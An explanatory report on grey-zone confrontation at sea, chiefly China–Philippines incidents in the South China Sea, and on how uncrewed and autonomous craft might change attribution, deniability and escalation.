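# Autonomous craft in grey-zone confrontation at sea: attribution and escalation

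## What is grey-zone confrontation at sea, and where do uncrewed craft come in?

Grey-zone confrontation at sea is pressure that one state (the coercer) puts on another (the target) with ships, aircraft and other craft. The pressure is strong enough to change who controls a stretch of water or seabed, but mild enough that the target does not respond with military force. Common forms are ramming, blocking, shadowing and water cannon. Most of the vessels involved have crews, but over the past two decades navies, companies and universities have put to sea a growing number of uncrewed boats, underwater vehicles and aircraft, which either have a remote operator or steer themselves. These craft have no crew to put at risk, many are cheap, and some are hard to trace to an owner. People disagree about whether these traits make coercion more frequent or more dangerous, partly because they conflate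 the traits.

### One incident, and what to call it

On 5 December 2026 a Chinese coast guard ship fired a water cannon at the BRP Teresa Magbanua, one of the Philippine coast guard's largest patrol ships, when it approached a Chinese research vessel more than 100 nautical miles off the north-western Philippines. ABC News' *US and Philippines condemn China's use of a water cannon* (2026) reported that Manila called the survey illegal because it took place in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the belt out to 200 nautical miles where a coastal state holds the rights to natural resources. In a statement published in Global Times' *CCG takes necessary measures against Philippine Coast Guard vessel* (2026), the Chinese coast guard presented the water cannon as lawful policing of a ship that had threatened the survey. Manila filed a diplomatic protest, Washington condemned China, and all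 three governments limited their responses to words. The United States has a treaty duty to defend the Philippines, but only if there is an "armed attack".

The grey zone is the range of coercive action that aims to change a situation while staying below the level that would bring a military response. This is close to a definition from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which FPRI's *Persistent Problems with the Gray Zone and an Old Way Forward* (2019) quotes to criticise it. FPRI objects that the term, defined this way, covers "essentially all state behavior" short of starting or fighting a war. The word "coercive" narrows it somewhat by excluding ordinary trade and diplomacy, but doesn't remove the problem. Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, complains that theorists of the grey zone list features instead of defining the term. Michael Mazarr,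 among the most sophisticated of them, lists integrated campaigns for political ends, mostly non-military tools, care to stay under the other side's red lines, and gradual movement. Mazarr has also conceded that such strategies "can be hard to distinguish from aggressive versions of garden-variety diplomacy". The vagueness does less harm at sea, because the acts are physical and an observer can usually see whether one ship blocked another.

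Definitions also differ on whether grey-zone activities must be concealed. NSI's *The Characterization and Conditions of the Gray Zone* (2017), which draws on work with US Special Operations Command, describes activities that "are ambiguous or cloud attribution". The Atlantic Council calls them often, but not always, covert. The incident of 5 December supports the Atlantic Council's looser definition. The Philippine coast guard filmed it and the Chinese coast guard announced it. The two sides disagreed about who had the right to be there, but nobody disputed which ship had fired at which.

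### Who does the pushing

A navy's warships carry an open threat of force, so using them comes closest to armed conflict. A coast guard can apply the same physical pressure but present it as law enforcement. A maritime militia consists of fishing or other civilian-looking vessels that a state organises, pays or directs to support its claims. A proxy is a separate armed group that a state supplies or backs. For example, the Houthi movement in Yemen probably used an Iranian-developed explosive boat against a Saudi frigate in 2017, according to *Uncrewed maritime vessels* (Savitz, 2024), a paper for a European centre that studies hybrid threats.

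The role of private operators is the least clear. Lindstrom argues in *A Surfacing Strategy* that China uses research ships, cargo fleets and fishing boats for state purposes through a policy of "military-civil fusion", so a vessel on civilian business may also gather data for the navy. The evidence is uneven. A September 2026 accusation that the shipping company COSCO spied while carrying cargo was publicly denied.

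Any of these actors can launch an uncrewed craft, and the craft itself may reveal little about who sent it or why. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025) cites Shanghai University's Jinghai boats, survey craft with both civilian and military uses that reportedly work in remote waters.

### The craft

"Uncrewed" is a better word than "unmanned" for these machines because, as Savitz notes, many people operate and maintain them from elsewhere. Sea-going craft that keep continuous contact with the surface are uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), and the rest are uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs). By late 2024, Savitz counted more than 250 types of USV and more than 200 types of UUV in production or development.

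USVs range from the size of a dinghy to that of a ship. The Wave Glider, a few metres long, is powered by sun and waves and works like a self-propelled sensor buoy. Boats of 7 to 11 metres guard harbours and clear mines. The American Sea Hunter is 42 metres long, and the US Navy's Overlord vessels are 60 to 90 metres. In May 2026 the US Navy chose seven companies to build prototypes of a medium USV, according to *The Silent AI Revolution Beneath the Seas*, Ojha's brief for an Indian defence think tank. Each prototype must cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with 25 tons of payload, or a little over four days of continuous running.

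Navies sort UUVs by diameter. One or two people can carry a small one, under about 25 centimetres across. Boeing's Orca, at 2.6 metres, needs a very large crane and usually a launch from shore. Size therefore bears on who could be responsible: almost any fishing boat could drop a small UUV over the side, while few organisations could put an Orca to sea. An underwater glider is a UUV that travels without a propeller. It changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn the vertical motion into forward motion. The American Deepglider weighs 62 kilograms, dives to 6,000 metres and can travel up to 8,500 kilometres. (The Wave Glider, despite its name, floats and counts as a USV.)

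Ships also launch uncrewed aircraft. *All eyes on China* (2026) reported that on 17 June 2026 US Marines and contractors flew a V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone made by Shield AI, off the flight deck of the USS Portland in the South China Sea.

| Craft | Endurance | Speed | Radio contact | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USV | Days to months, if it moves slowly | Faster than a UUV, slower than an aircraft | Full, though a low antenna shortens the range | Middling; some designs sit very low in the water |
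| Powered UUV | Usually hours on batteries; longer if it can surface and run an engine | A few kilometres per hour | Almost none when submerged | Very hard to find |
| Underwater glider | Weeks to months | Slower still | Only at the surface | Very hard to find |
| Aerial drone | Usually hours | Tens to hundreds of kilometres per hour | Full | Radar generally finds it easily |

Uncrewed craft vary widely in price, though discussions of them often assume they are cheap. Baker puts military sea-going craft at anywhere from thousands of dollars to tens or even hundreds of millions, depending on size, mission and payload, with general-purpose commercial models towards the lower end. A government can accept the loss of a small survey vehicle far more easily than the loss of a 60-metre ship, even if the ship has no crew.

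Uncrewed craft can watch, shadow or block other vessels in a confrontation. Slow craft with long endurance are well suited to watching, and may deter an intruder if visible or catch it in the act if hidden. The Wave Glider is too slow for shadowing, but the Sea Hunter, which the Pentagon's research agency developed to track submarines, is fast enough. For blocking, Singaporean and Israeli forces have used the Protector, a small armed boat, against small-boat attacks for more than a decade.

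Ramming is a more speculative use. Savitz proposes that NATO members build USVs of about 11 metres, with no explosives aboard, to respond in kind to ramming like that practised by Chinese vessels in the South China Sea, and expects little risk of escalation. Savitz concedes that this depends on the other side believing the boats are harmless. Ukrainian forces in the Black Sea and the Houthis in the Red Sea have both sent uncrewed boats full of explosives at ships, so a captain who sees an uncrewed boat approaching fast has good reason to assume it is carrying explosives.

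A UUV can inspect a seabed cable or pipeline, leave a sensor beside it or tamper with it. Uncrewed craft can also attack outright from above or below the surface, and the attack can be delayed. For example, China has unveiled an extra-large UUV, the AJX002, that lays mines.

### Who, or what, is steering

A person elsewhere controls a remotely operated craft through a communications link. An autonomous craft carries out some or all of its mission using its own software, without a person directing each action. Many craft fall in between. A RAND scale that Savitz reproduces starts at level 0, which is full remote control. At level 1 the boat follows set waypoints but cannot avoid collisions, at level 2 it can also avoid them, and at level 3 it works out the best course to a target. Level 4 is autonomy under most conditions, and level 5 is autonomy under all conditions. Engineers can usually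 move a boat up the scale with new software and few hardware changes, so sailors watching a boat approach may be unable to tell from its hull whether a person or software is steering it.

Submerged UUVs are hard to communicate with. Water absorbs radio energy so quickly that a signal typically carries only metres. Sound goes further, but it conveys very little data, and layers in the water make its range unpredictable. A UUV that transmits sound also gives up its main advantage, concealment, as does one that surfaces to use radio. A cable to a ship or the shore works for inspection vehicles but ties them to one place. Two American companies, Northrop Grumman and Seatrec, have worked on a system in which the UUV releases a floating capsule that transmits only after the vehicle has left the area. This lets the UUV send reports but not receive commands. A submerged UUV with no cable therefore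 has to make its own decisions, and its owner may have no way to call it off.

USV operators can choose whether to keep a link to the boat. A link lets a human step in, but an opponent can jam it, and the boat's constant transmissions make it easier to track. In 2024 Savitz expected only partial autonomy from USVs in the near term, because even human crews fairly often fail to avoid collisions at sea. Ambitions have since grown. Ojha reports that the US Navy's medium USV must operate autonomously by day and night and must be able, on command, to run with no radio emissions at all. While it runs silent, its operators have little more control over it than over a submerged UUV.

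### Disowning an act and answering it

Attribution means establishing, with enough confidence to respond, who built a craft, who launched it and who gave the order. These may be different parties, and identifying one may not identify the others. If a Houthi crew launches a boat of Iranian design, investigators may learn who built it from the wreckage and who launched it from the Houthis' own claims, but still not know whether anyone in Tehran gave an order.

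Deniability is a state's ability to disown an act, whether or not others believe the denial. Savitz imagines Russia covertly laying mines near Baltic ports and then blaming leftover ordnance from the Second World War. Hardly anyone would believe this, but it might still be useful because it would give a target that wants to avoid a fight a reason not to start one.

A threshold is a line that, when crossed, changes how the other side responds, such as the death of a sailor or an "armed attack" under the American treaty with the Philippines. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a confrontation. According to Baker, it can result from a single dramatic act or from sustained pressure.

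None of these ideas depends on whether a craft has a crew. In September 2026 a Chinese WZ-7 drone joined navy and coast guard drills near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both China and the Philippines claim. *‘Qinghaihu’ replenishment ship, WZ-7 drone join South China Sea military-coast guard drills* (Fan and Liang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, publicised the drone's part. Although the aircraft had no crew, Beijing wanted people to know whose it was and could not plausibly deny owning it.

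Finland seized the tanker Eagle S and its crew after a power cable and four telecom lines were cut in the Baltic on Christmas Day 2024. A Finnish court dismissed the case against the crew in October 2025, and by Ojha's account prosecutors had failed to show that the damage was deliberate. Holding the crew did not establish intent, let alone that a state had ordered the damage.

An uncrewed craft may be riskier to leave behind than a crewed one, even though it has no crew who could confess or whose release might require an admission. A captured hull can hold ample evidence, and neither the software nor a remote operator may detect in time that the craft should be scuttled. Software control is a separate property, since a remotely operated boat and an autonomous one can look alike, fly the same flag and belong to the same navy.

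### Four questions

The effect of uncrewed craft on coercion at sea depends on the answers to four questions, and some of the effects could offset others. For example, responses could become milder while incidents become more frequent.

1. **Will coercers act more often?** This turns on what an attempt costs them. Having no crew matters most here, since commanders can send an uncrewed craft into dangers they would not ask sailors to face, including one-way missions. A low price helps too, where the craft really has one.

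2. **Can targets tell who acted?** Here deniability matters, and it depends on how stealthy the craft is, whether anyone recovers it, and how many actors could have launched it.

3. **How strongly will targets respond?** Two situations are easy to confuse. When a state loses its own uncrewed craft, it has no dead to avenge. When somebody else's uncrewed craft hits a crewed ship, sailors can die just as they would from a crewed attack. Restraint in the first situation is poor evidence of restraint in the second.

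4. **What happens as small acts accumulate?** Milevski describes a contest of endurance in which the coercer advances wherever the defender is absent, and the defender has to be present everywhere. RAND's *Response Options for Coercive Aggression Below the Threshold of Major War* accepts that gradual and sometimes unattributable acts are hard to stop, and advises the United States to pick out a few aggressive ones to deter. Craft that stay out for weeks could help either side. A coercer could keep up a presence that no crew would tolerate, and a target could keep watch for less money. The Philippine Navy already has American-donated Tritons, solar-powered craft that work on and below the surface for up to thirty days. More craft in disputed water also means more chances of a collision that neither government intended, and software control matters most at that point, because there may be no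 one on either side in a position to prevent it.

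## How do coast guards and maritime militias coerce without starting a war?

Crewed ships have done nearly all of the coercing at sea so far, so any claim that uncrewed craft make coercion more frequent, harder to attribute or more dangerous is a comparison with crewed ships. The South China Sea is the best place to study how crewed ships coerce, because China keeps a large coast guard and militia presence there and the Philippines, the target of much of the recent pressure, films what the Chinese ships do.

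### Who commands the ships, and who pays for them

The China Coast Guard is a police force inside the armed forces, one of the three parts of the People's Armed Police, which has about 500,000 personnel. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) calls it China's front-line force in disputed waters, with navy ships watching over it and ready to step in. Since June 2024, a Chinese regulation has let its officers detain foreigners for up to 60 days without trial if they are accused of illegal activity in waters China claims.

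China's maritime militia consists of civilians, mostly fishermen, who keep their day jobs and serve when the state calls on them. The militia and the coast guard both ultimately answer to the Central Military Commission, which runs the country's armed forces. Army officers posted to a city, county or town train and manage the militiamen, according to CIMSEC's *No Ordinary Boats*.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Maritime Militia* (Poling, Mallory and Prétat, 2021) is the fullest account of the militia. The US State Department funded the study, but much of its evidence is Chinese: official documents, local news and subsidy notices. Poling and colleagues distinguish professional militia vessels from the more numerous "Spratly Backbone" boats. The professional vessels are purpose-built or refitted with militia money, and have weapons stores and large water cannons. The backbone boats are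 fishing vessels at least 35 metres long, whose owners receive subsidies to work around the Spratly Islands, a group of disputed reefs in the southern part of the South China Sea. In 2017 officials in the city of Taishan reminded backbone owners of their "political responsibilities" there, but also told them to avoid major foreign incidents. Poling and colleagues infer that the professional vessels do most of the ramming and other aggressive work.

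The owner of a backbone vessel can make a profit without catching any fish. Under the rates for 2015 to 2019, a trawler of 55 metres or more with a powerful engine could draw up to 24,175 yuan (about $3,700) in special fuel subsidy for each day in the Spratlys, on top of the ordinary subsidy. To be paid, owners have to keep a boat there for at least 280 days a year, according to *Dropping the Act*, from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a project of the Washington think tank CSIS. If the old rate still held, the special subsidy alone would come to around $1 million a year for one large boat. An uncrewed craft would be a cheaper way of occupying a reef only if it could keep station for less than that.

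### How many there are

AMTI follows coast guard ships through AIS, the radio system on which ships broadcast their identity and position. Crews can switch it off, so the totals are minimums. Most militia boats don't show up on AIS, so AMTI counts hulls 45 to 65 metres long in satellite images of each reef about four times a month and estimates the numbers for the days in between.

Coast guard patrols across six disputed locations grew by about a third in two years, according to AMTI's *China Coast Guard Patrols in 2024* and *Eyes on the Prize*. The militia also grew and reached a record in 2025, according to AMTI's *All Together Now*. Patrols rose most steeply at Scarborough Shoal, where AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) recorded almost as many in six months as in the whole previous year. In the table, a ship-day is one ship spending one day at a location.

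| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast guard ship-days, six locations | 1,652 | 1,939 | 2,183 | – |
| Coast guard ship-days, Scarborough Shoal only | – | 516 | 1,099 | 933 |
| Militia vessels, daily average | 195 | 232 | 241 | – |

SCSPI, a Chinese think tank, objects to treating such figures as a measure of coercion. Its argument is that coast guards everywhere identify, monitor and warn other vessels, and that sending them in place of warships is a form of restraint. The point about warships is fair. But the ships at Scarborough do more than monitor, and here the two sides nearly agree on the facts. Powell (2025), in *China's Expanding Control Over Scarborough Shoal*, found that coast guard and militia vessels routinely kept Philippine government ships 25 nautical miles or more from the reef. Li and Fan (2026), in *China Coast Guard holds law-enforcement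 drill near Huangyan Dao*, an article in the state-run Global Times, put China's "legitimate control" there at more than 24. (Huangyan Dao is the Chinese name for Scarborough.)

### Scarborough Shoal, 2012

China gained that control without firing a shot. In April 2012, a Philippine navy plane spotted eight Chinese fishing boats at the shoal. The Philippines sent its naval flagship, the Gregorio del Pilar, which arrived two days later and sent a party aboard the boats to inspect them. According to Poling and colleagues, the inspectors found endangered clams and sharks, but the fishermen had already sent a distress call, and two Chinese law-enforcement ships arrived before the Filipinos could arrest anyone.

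The standoff lasted for months. Beijing eventually had eight law-enforcement vessels and dozens of fishing boats there, and researchers later used Chinese media reports to trace the fishing boats to the militia of Tanmen, a town on Hainan island. Poling and colleagues record no injuries or damaged ships. Manila said it was policing poachers in its own waters, while Beijing said a foreign warship was harassing Chinese fishermen in Chinese waters. The Philippine ships left that June. Philippine officials later said that both sides had agreed to leave but China had stayed, while China denied any such deal. AMTI's *Holding the Line* (2025) describes a permanent Chinese coast guard presence ever since. In 2013 President Xi Jinping visited the Tanmen militia and held it up as a model.

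In this case, the crews helped China coerce the Philippines. Fishermen facing arrest by a foreign navy gave China a reason to send police ships, and once those ships arrived, the Philippines could not remove anyone without a confrontation it was likely to lose. If the eight boats had been uncrewed, the Philippine navy could have towed them away, and China could have complained about the seizure of property but would have had no one to rescue.

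### Second Thomas Shoal, 17 June 2024

Second Thomas Shoal, in the Spratlys, has seen the worst violence of recent years. The Philippines ran an old warship, the BRP Sierra Madre, aground there in 1999 and still keeps troops on board, who depend on supplies brought by boat. On 17 June 2024, two inflatable navy boats were carrying food, firearms and other stores to them.

Chinese personnel in more than eight motorboats repeatedly rammed the inflatables and then boarded them, Philippine officials said in ABC News' *Philippines demands China return rifles and pay for boat damage after hostilities*. They slashed and battered the boats with machetes, knives and hammers, and took navigation equipment and eight rifles still in their cases. They also sounded sirens to disrupt communication, according to the Philippine military, which released footage two days later. The Chinese personnel towed both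 boats away, and The Maritime Executive's *Video Shows China Coast Guard Ramming and Threatening Philippine Soldiers* (2024) reported that Philippine forces later recovered them damaged. Several Filipinos were hurt. Seaman Jeffry Facundo, who lost a thumb, described the clash to a Senate hearing the following week (Bloomberg, 2024). Surgeons reattached the thumb, according to the US Department of Defense.

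China's coast guard said that a Philippine supply ship had ignored repeated warnings and "deliberately collided" with a Chinese vessel at about 5:59 in the morning, according to the Wikipedia article *June 2024 Second Thomas Shoal incident*. Beijing also said that its officers had taken "no direct measures" against Filipino personnel and had been "professional and restrained", according to *SCS News No.129* (2024), a digest of press reports from the NUS Centre for International Law. The claim that officers took "no direct measures" is hard to reconcile with the injuries and the footage.

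American sources disagree about which Chinese force was responsible for the clash at Second Thomas Shoal. The Department of Defense attributes it to the maritime militia. AMTI's *Shifting Tactics at Second Thomas Shoal* (2024) attributes the ramming and boarding to the coast guard, with the militia and navy in support.

The Philippine government took a week to decide what to call the event. On 21 June, Executive Secretary Lucas Bersamin said it was "probably a misunderstanding or an accident" and that Manila was not ready to class it as an armed attack, according to Inquirer's *'Misunderstanding or accident'*. Marcos then flew to Palawan, the nearest large island, and spoke to the officers concerned. On 24 June, Defence Secretary Gilberto Teodoro called the event "an aggressive and illegal use of force", according to The Philippine Star's *China used illegal force to stop Ayungin mission*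 (2024). ("Ayungin" is the Philippine name for the shoal.) Manila Bulletin's *Ayungin incident a deliberate, aggressive action by China, not an accident* reported that Teodoro repeated this under oath in the Senate.

Manila described the clash in stronger terms but did not escalate its response. At the same briefing on 24 June, a presidential adviser said that Manila was not considering invoking its defence treaty with Washington, according to Daily Tribune's *Gibo* (2024). The national security adviser, Eduardo Año, said in Inquirer's *China's actions in West PH Sea not 'armed attack' by int'l definition* that the clash fell outside the definition of an armed attack in both the treaty and the UN Charter. The coast guard's spokesman, Jay Tarriela, was more open about the motive. In remarks carried by Rappler, he urged people not to call it an armed attack, or read it as something that would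 trigger the treaty, because that would cause bigger trouble. Although Manila knew who had attacked its boats, it had strong reason to avoid a term that could bring the treaty into play.

The Philippines demanded that China return the rifles and pay for the boats. The two governments then reached a provisional understanding that let supplies through to the Sierra Madre.

### From the collision of August 2025 to the water cannon of December 2026

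On 11 August 2025 two Philippine coast guard ships, the BRP Teresa Magbanua and the BRP Suluan, were escorting a supply ship for Filipino fishermen near Scarborough Shoal. The Maritime Executive's *After One Year, China Acknowledges Fatal South China Sea Collision* reconstructs what happened next. A Chinese coast guard cutter, CCG 3104, had used its water cannon and was closing on the Suluan from behind. A Chinese navy destroyer, the Guilin, tried to cut the Suluan off by crossing at high speed from the right. The Suluan accelerated out of the way, which put the destroyer directly in front of the cutter. The collision crushed about nine metres of the cutter's bow and dented the destroyer.

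The Philippine coast guard announced the collision the same day and offered help. China acknowledged no casualties. About a year later, the People's Armed Police named two coast guard members, aged 21 and 25, as "martyrs" who had died on 11 August 2025 in a "frontline rights defense operation" in the South China Sea. Observers quickly matched the date to the collision.

The two men died in an accident between Chinese ships, and they would have survived if the cutter had been uncrewed. The crew of the Suluan would have been in just as much danger, since a ship of that size does the same damage with or without people on board. Beijing's silence also complicates the idea that sailors' deaths force a government to retaliate. A state that controls the news of its own losses can wait a year before admitting them, and by then it faces little pressure to respond.

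A Filipino sailor was also hurt at Second Thomas Shoal in 2026, despite the understanding on supplies. Reuters' *Chinese Coast Guard Struck Navy Sailor in South China Sea Encounter* (2026), published on 20 July, gives the Philippine account. A Chinese coast guard boat carrying eight people approached the Sierra Madre to take photographs and video. When two Philippine navy boats moved to drive it off, one of the Chinese struck the sailor on the head with a wooden baton. The Philippine military released a 25-second clip of the blow, and the country's foreign ministry said the violence warranted diplomatic action. Chinese officials did not immediately reply to Reuters, though Beijing generally denies aggressive conduct and accuses the Philippines of trespassing.

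In September a Chinese coast guard ship and a Philippine boat on a refuelling mission collided near Sabina Shoal in the Spratlys. The Philippine coast guard called it ramming and China blamed the Philippines, according to Reuters' *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026). China's opponents use some of the same methods. In October Beijing said Taiwan must "bear the consequences" after Taiwan's coast guard turned a water cannon on a Chinese fishing boat near the Pratas Islands.

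In the water-cannon encounter of 5 December 2026, the Chinese coast guard followed a procedure it had already rehearsed. Li and Fan had watched it drill near Scarborough that September, when it practised identifying a vessel, warning it by voice, controlling its route and using the water cannon, followed by boarding and forced towing. In December the Chinese ship Zhongjian followed the same steps but stopped after the water cannon, by the coast guard's own account in China Daily's *China Coast Guard takes steps after Philippine vessel disrupts marine survey operations* (2026). The target was again the Teresa Magbanua, which Beijing accused of endangering a survey that Manila called illegal. ABC News noted that the encounter took place closer to the Philippine archipelago than earlier ones. Both sides could predict roughly what the other would do, which is one reason why so many encounters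 go no further than water cannon and a diplomatic note.

### Where the lines are

In May 2023 the United States and the Philippines set a limit on coercion by issuing joint defence guidelines under their 1951 treaty. The guidelines confirm that the treaty covers an armed attack on either country's public vessels, aircraft or armed forces, including their coast guards, anywhere in the South China Sea. China directs most of its pressure at coast guard ships, so naming them closed a gap. But the guidelines leave open what counts as an armed attack, a long-standing legal question.

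At a security conference in Singapore on 31 May 2024, Marcos said that if a wilful act killed a Filipino, it would be very close to an act of war, and the Philippines would respond accordingly. His warning depended on both a death and a deliberate act.

The clash at Second Thomas Shoal tested this red line seventeen days later. Chinese personnel boarded navy boats, took military rifles and maimed a sailor, and Manila found that they had acted deliberately. AMTI judged that no earlier incident had come as close to an armed attack that would trigger American commitments. The clash met almost every condition for crossing the line, but no one was killed, and Manila ruled that the line had not been crossed. The baton blow of 2026 was further from crossing it.

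Some red lines can be crossed without anyone dying. AMTI counts land reclamation or a permanent structure at Scarborough as traditional red lines, and China has approached these with uncrewed objects, including buoys, floating barriers and, in May 2026, a platform six metres square inside the lagoon. Deaths are also not a reliable trigger for armed conflict. In 1974 Chinese militiamen in the Paracel Islands shot dead two South Vietnamese commandos, South Vietnamese ships returned fire, and a naval battle followed, though both sides had been reinforcing for days and Chinese commandos had trained for the operation. When two Chinese fishermen drowned in an incident with Taiwan's coast guard in February 2024, the escalation that followed stayed within the grey zone. Beijing called for more patrols, and Chinese coast guard entries into restricted waters around Taiwan's outlying islands rose from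 8 a week in 2023 to 13 a week in 2024, according to the Department of Defense.

An uncrewed Chinese boat that killed a Filipino would still meet the first condition of Marcos's line, although intention may be harder to show. Ramming a Philippine drone would kill no Filipino, so replacing crewed patrols with uncrewed ones would protect sailors but also remove much of what makes ramming risky for China.

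### How targets respond

States routinely respond with protests, but the effect of these is hard to isolate. Manila protested over the platform in the Scarborough lagoon, and China removed it on 17 June 2026. But China may have planned to remove the platform anyway, since Chinese officials had called it a temporary research facility and a Chinese survey ship had just finished an expedition there.

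The Philippines has also sent more ships. Its coast guard vessels spent nearly 27 days a month at sea in 2025, up from 17 or 18 the year before, according to Inquirer's *China Coast Guard patrols got 'closer to Luzon' in 2025*. Near Scarborough, AMTI counted an average of 43 Philippine ship-days a month in the first half of 2026, up from 30 a year earlier. Chinese ship-days rose faster, from 90 a month to 156, so China's presence grew from three times the Philippines' to more than three and a half times. Ships from the two sides met on 112 days in the first half of 2026.

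Vietnam resisted more forcefully in 2014, when China placed an oil rig in disputed waters 120 nautical miles off a Vietnamese island. Vietnam immediately sent six law-enforcement ships. By mid-May, China was complaining of 60 Vietnamese vessels, while Vietnam counted 130 Chinese ones. Both sides rammed vessels and used water cannons, and a Vietnamese fishing boat sank, though its crew survived. China removed the rig in July, a month early, and said the work was complete. Vietnam may have forced the withdrawal, but China's explanation also fits the facts.

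The bargain over Second Thomas Shoal had a more visible result, as Chinese coast guard patrols there fell from 288 ship-days in 2024 to 131 in 2025. Over the same period, patrols at nearby Sabina Shoal rose from 139 ship-days to 405, so at least some of the pressure seems to have moved there.

Publicity is the most distinctive Philippine response. Since early 2023 the coast guard has filmed encounters, released the footage quickly and taken journalists on patrol. China's patrol total has risen every year since, which is discouraging if the aim was to shame China into sending fewer ships. The increase doesn't prove that publicity failed, because nobody knows how many ships China would have sent otherwise, and the Philippines was also sending more of its own. Li and Fan present Chinese control measures as a reaction to those Philippine voyages and promise that more provocation will bring stronger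 measures.

Publicity seems to have affected how China behaves on camera. Its coast guard now flies drones to record encounters, and it released its own video of the December 2026 incident a day later. Global Times' *Hit by a water cannon again?* (2026) dismissed the Philippine clips as edited scenes from a staged provocation. Some ships, however, have become harder to follow. The coast guard's largest vessel periodically switched off its public tracking signal in 2024, which the Department of Defense thinks was probably meant to hide its operations.

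The clearest change is in the militia. In 2024 most of its boats stopped anchoring at empty reefs, where they might pretend to fish, and spent their days in the harbours of China's island bases. According to AMTI, pretending had become pointless because everyone now knew what the boats were. It later suggested that the backbone fleet was losing value to Beijing for the same reason. Philippine footage was only partly responsible for this exposure. Satellite images and years of research on Chinese documents also contributed. Exposure did not shrink the fleet, which was larger in 2025 than in any earlier year AMTI had measured.

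### What is actually in doubt

Writers on the grey zone often treat deniability as the militia's main purpose. Ang, a Singaporean naval officer, argues in *Deterring Maritime Gray Zone Aggression Ethically with Emerging Technologies* (2019) that militiamen on fishing boats let a state benefit from their actions while denying responsibility. Poling and colleagues wrote that the fleet's civilian appearance gave Beijing "a powerful degree of deniability".

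That deniability concerns the government's role, not the boats' nationality. Chinese law requires a fishing boat's name to show its province and, in most cases, its home port, so a legible photograph of the hull is usually enough to tell where it comes from. Owners also make little effort to hide their identity. Of the militia and likely militia vessels whose ownership Poling and colleagues could trace, 90 per cent belonged to their ultimate beneficiary either directly or through one intermediate company. Most of those ownership networks, however, had no visible link to the government. The government is connected to the boats through subsidies, training and orders, which take longer to find.

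In March 2009 five Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship, south of Hainan. Three were government ships, which kept their distance. The other two were trawlers, whose crews tried to snag the Impeccable's towed sonar with boat hooks, then stopped their boats directly in front of the ship, forcing it to make an emergency stop. The Americans could see that the trawlers were Chinese and that the government ships were coordinating with them. Researchers later established that the trawlers belonged to the militia of Sanya, a city on Hainan, but by then it was too late for a useful response.

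The hardest case is a sinking. One night in June 2019, the Chinese trawler Yue Mao Bin Yu 42212 ran into the Gem-Ver, a Philippine fishing boat anchored on Reed Bank. The trawler reportedly turned off its lights and left the crew in the water, where they would probably have drowned if a Vietnamese boat had not come by. The trawler's name showed where it came from, since "Yue" stands for Guangdong province and "Mao Bin" for a district of the city of Maoming. Two years later, Poling and colleagues had considerable evidence that it was a militia vessel but still could not prove it. If the Filipinos had died, Manila would have known the trawler's home port but would still have had to argue about whether the collision was an accident and whether the Chinese state was involved. If an unmarked uncrewed boat had hit the Gem-Ver, Manila might not have known even the home port.

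## Why might cheap, crewless craft lower the threshold for coercion, and why might they not?

An unmarked uncrewed boat would have been harder to trace than the trawler that hit the Gem-Ver, and its owner would have had no crew to worry about. This suggests that governments will use such boats more readily than trawlers. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) traces this idea to scholars such as Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera, who expect states to start more conflicts when technology makes offensive action look easier. Their theories explain why a government begins a confrontation better than how its opponent responds, and a coercer has to consider both.

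### Rungs, thresholds and chance

The best-known description of escalation is the 44-rung ladder in the American strategist Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965). It runs from an "ostensible crisis" at the bottom to "spasm or insensate war" at the top, and nuclear weapons first go off at rung 15. Most of what coast guards do to each other in the South China Sea would fit on rungs 7 ("legal" harassment) and 8 (harassing acts of violence). A state climbs by acting more intensely, widening the area of the dispute, or both. Kahn offered the ladder as a metaphor and did not think states had to take the rungs in order.

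Uncrewed craft arguably add options at the low end of escalation. A government that once had to choose between a diplomatic protest and a patrol ship can now send a drone. This gives it one more place to stop, but also an easier first step, and we can't tell which effect is larger from the range of options alone.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought the important feature of a conflict was the lines that both sides can recognise. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), as Lin-Greenberg quotes it, thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". One of Schelling's examples was poison gas. Enemies can keep to a limit of "no gas" without discussing it, but a limit of "some gas" leaves them to argue about how much and where. The death of a sailor is a similarly clear line, and President Marcos used it as one in 2024. Damage to an uncrewed boat has no such natural line. Governments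 would have to decide whether a scratched hull, a stolen sensor or a sunk vessel worth $50 million counts, and neither side will know the other's limit until governments have responded consistently to a few cases.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also explained how a state can threaten something that it would be mad to do, by making a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't credibly promise to start a ruinous war, but it can start something that might get out of hand and leave the other side to decide whether to back off. Dangerous manoeuvring at sea works this way. A captain who cuts across another ship's bow need not intend a collision, because the risk of one is enough to make the other captain turn. Collisions do happen, and one near Scarborough Shoal in August 2025 killed two Chinese coast guards.

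The effect of removing crews on this threat depends on whose crew is missing. If both boats are uncrewed, a collision costs only money, so there is little reason to give way. If an uncrewed boat runs at a crewed ship, only the people on the target are in danger, which puts the coercer in a better position than it could have with a crewed ship. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver gains by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A boat that steers itself without a radio link is in nearly the same position, since its owner can't make it swerve. But this only works if the other captain knows about it, and sailors usually can't tell from a boat's hull who or what is steering.

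### Safe small fights and quick small gains

Glenn Snyder's 1965 essay *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* gave the classic explanation of why nuclear-armed rivals might fight more at lower levels. If neither side can win a nuclear war and both know it, each can expect the other to hold back from starting one, which makes smaller clashes safer. Scholars now call this the stability–instability paradox. Snyder also noted that the fear of a small fight growing into a large one might instead deter the small fight.

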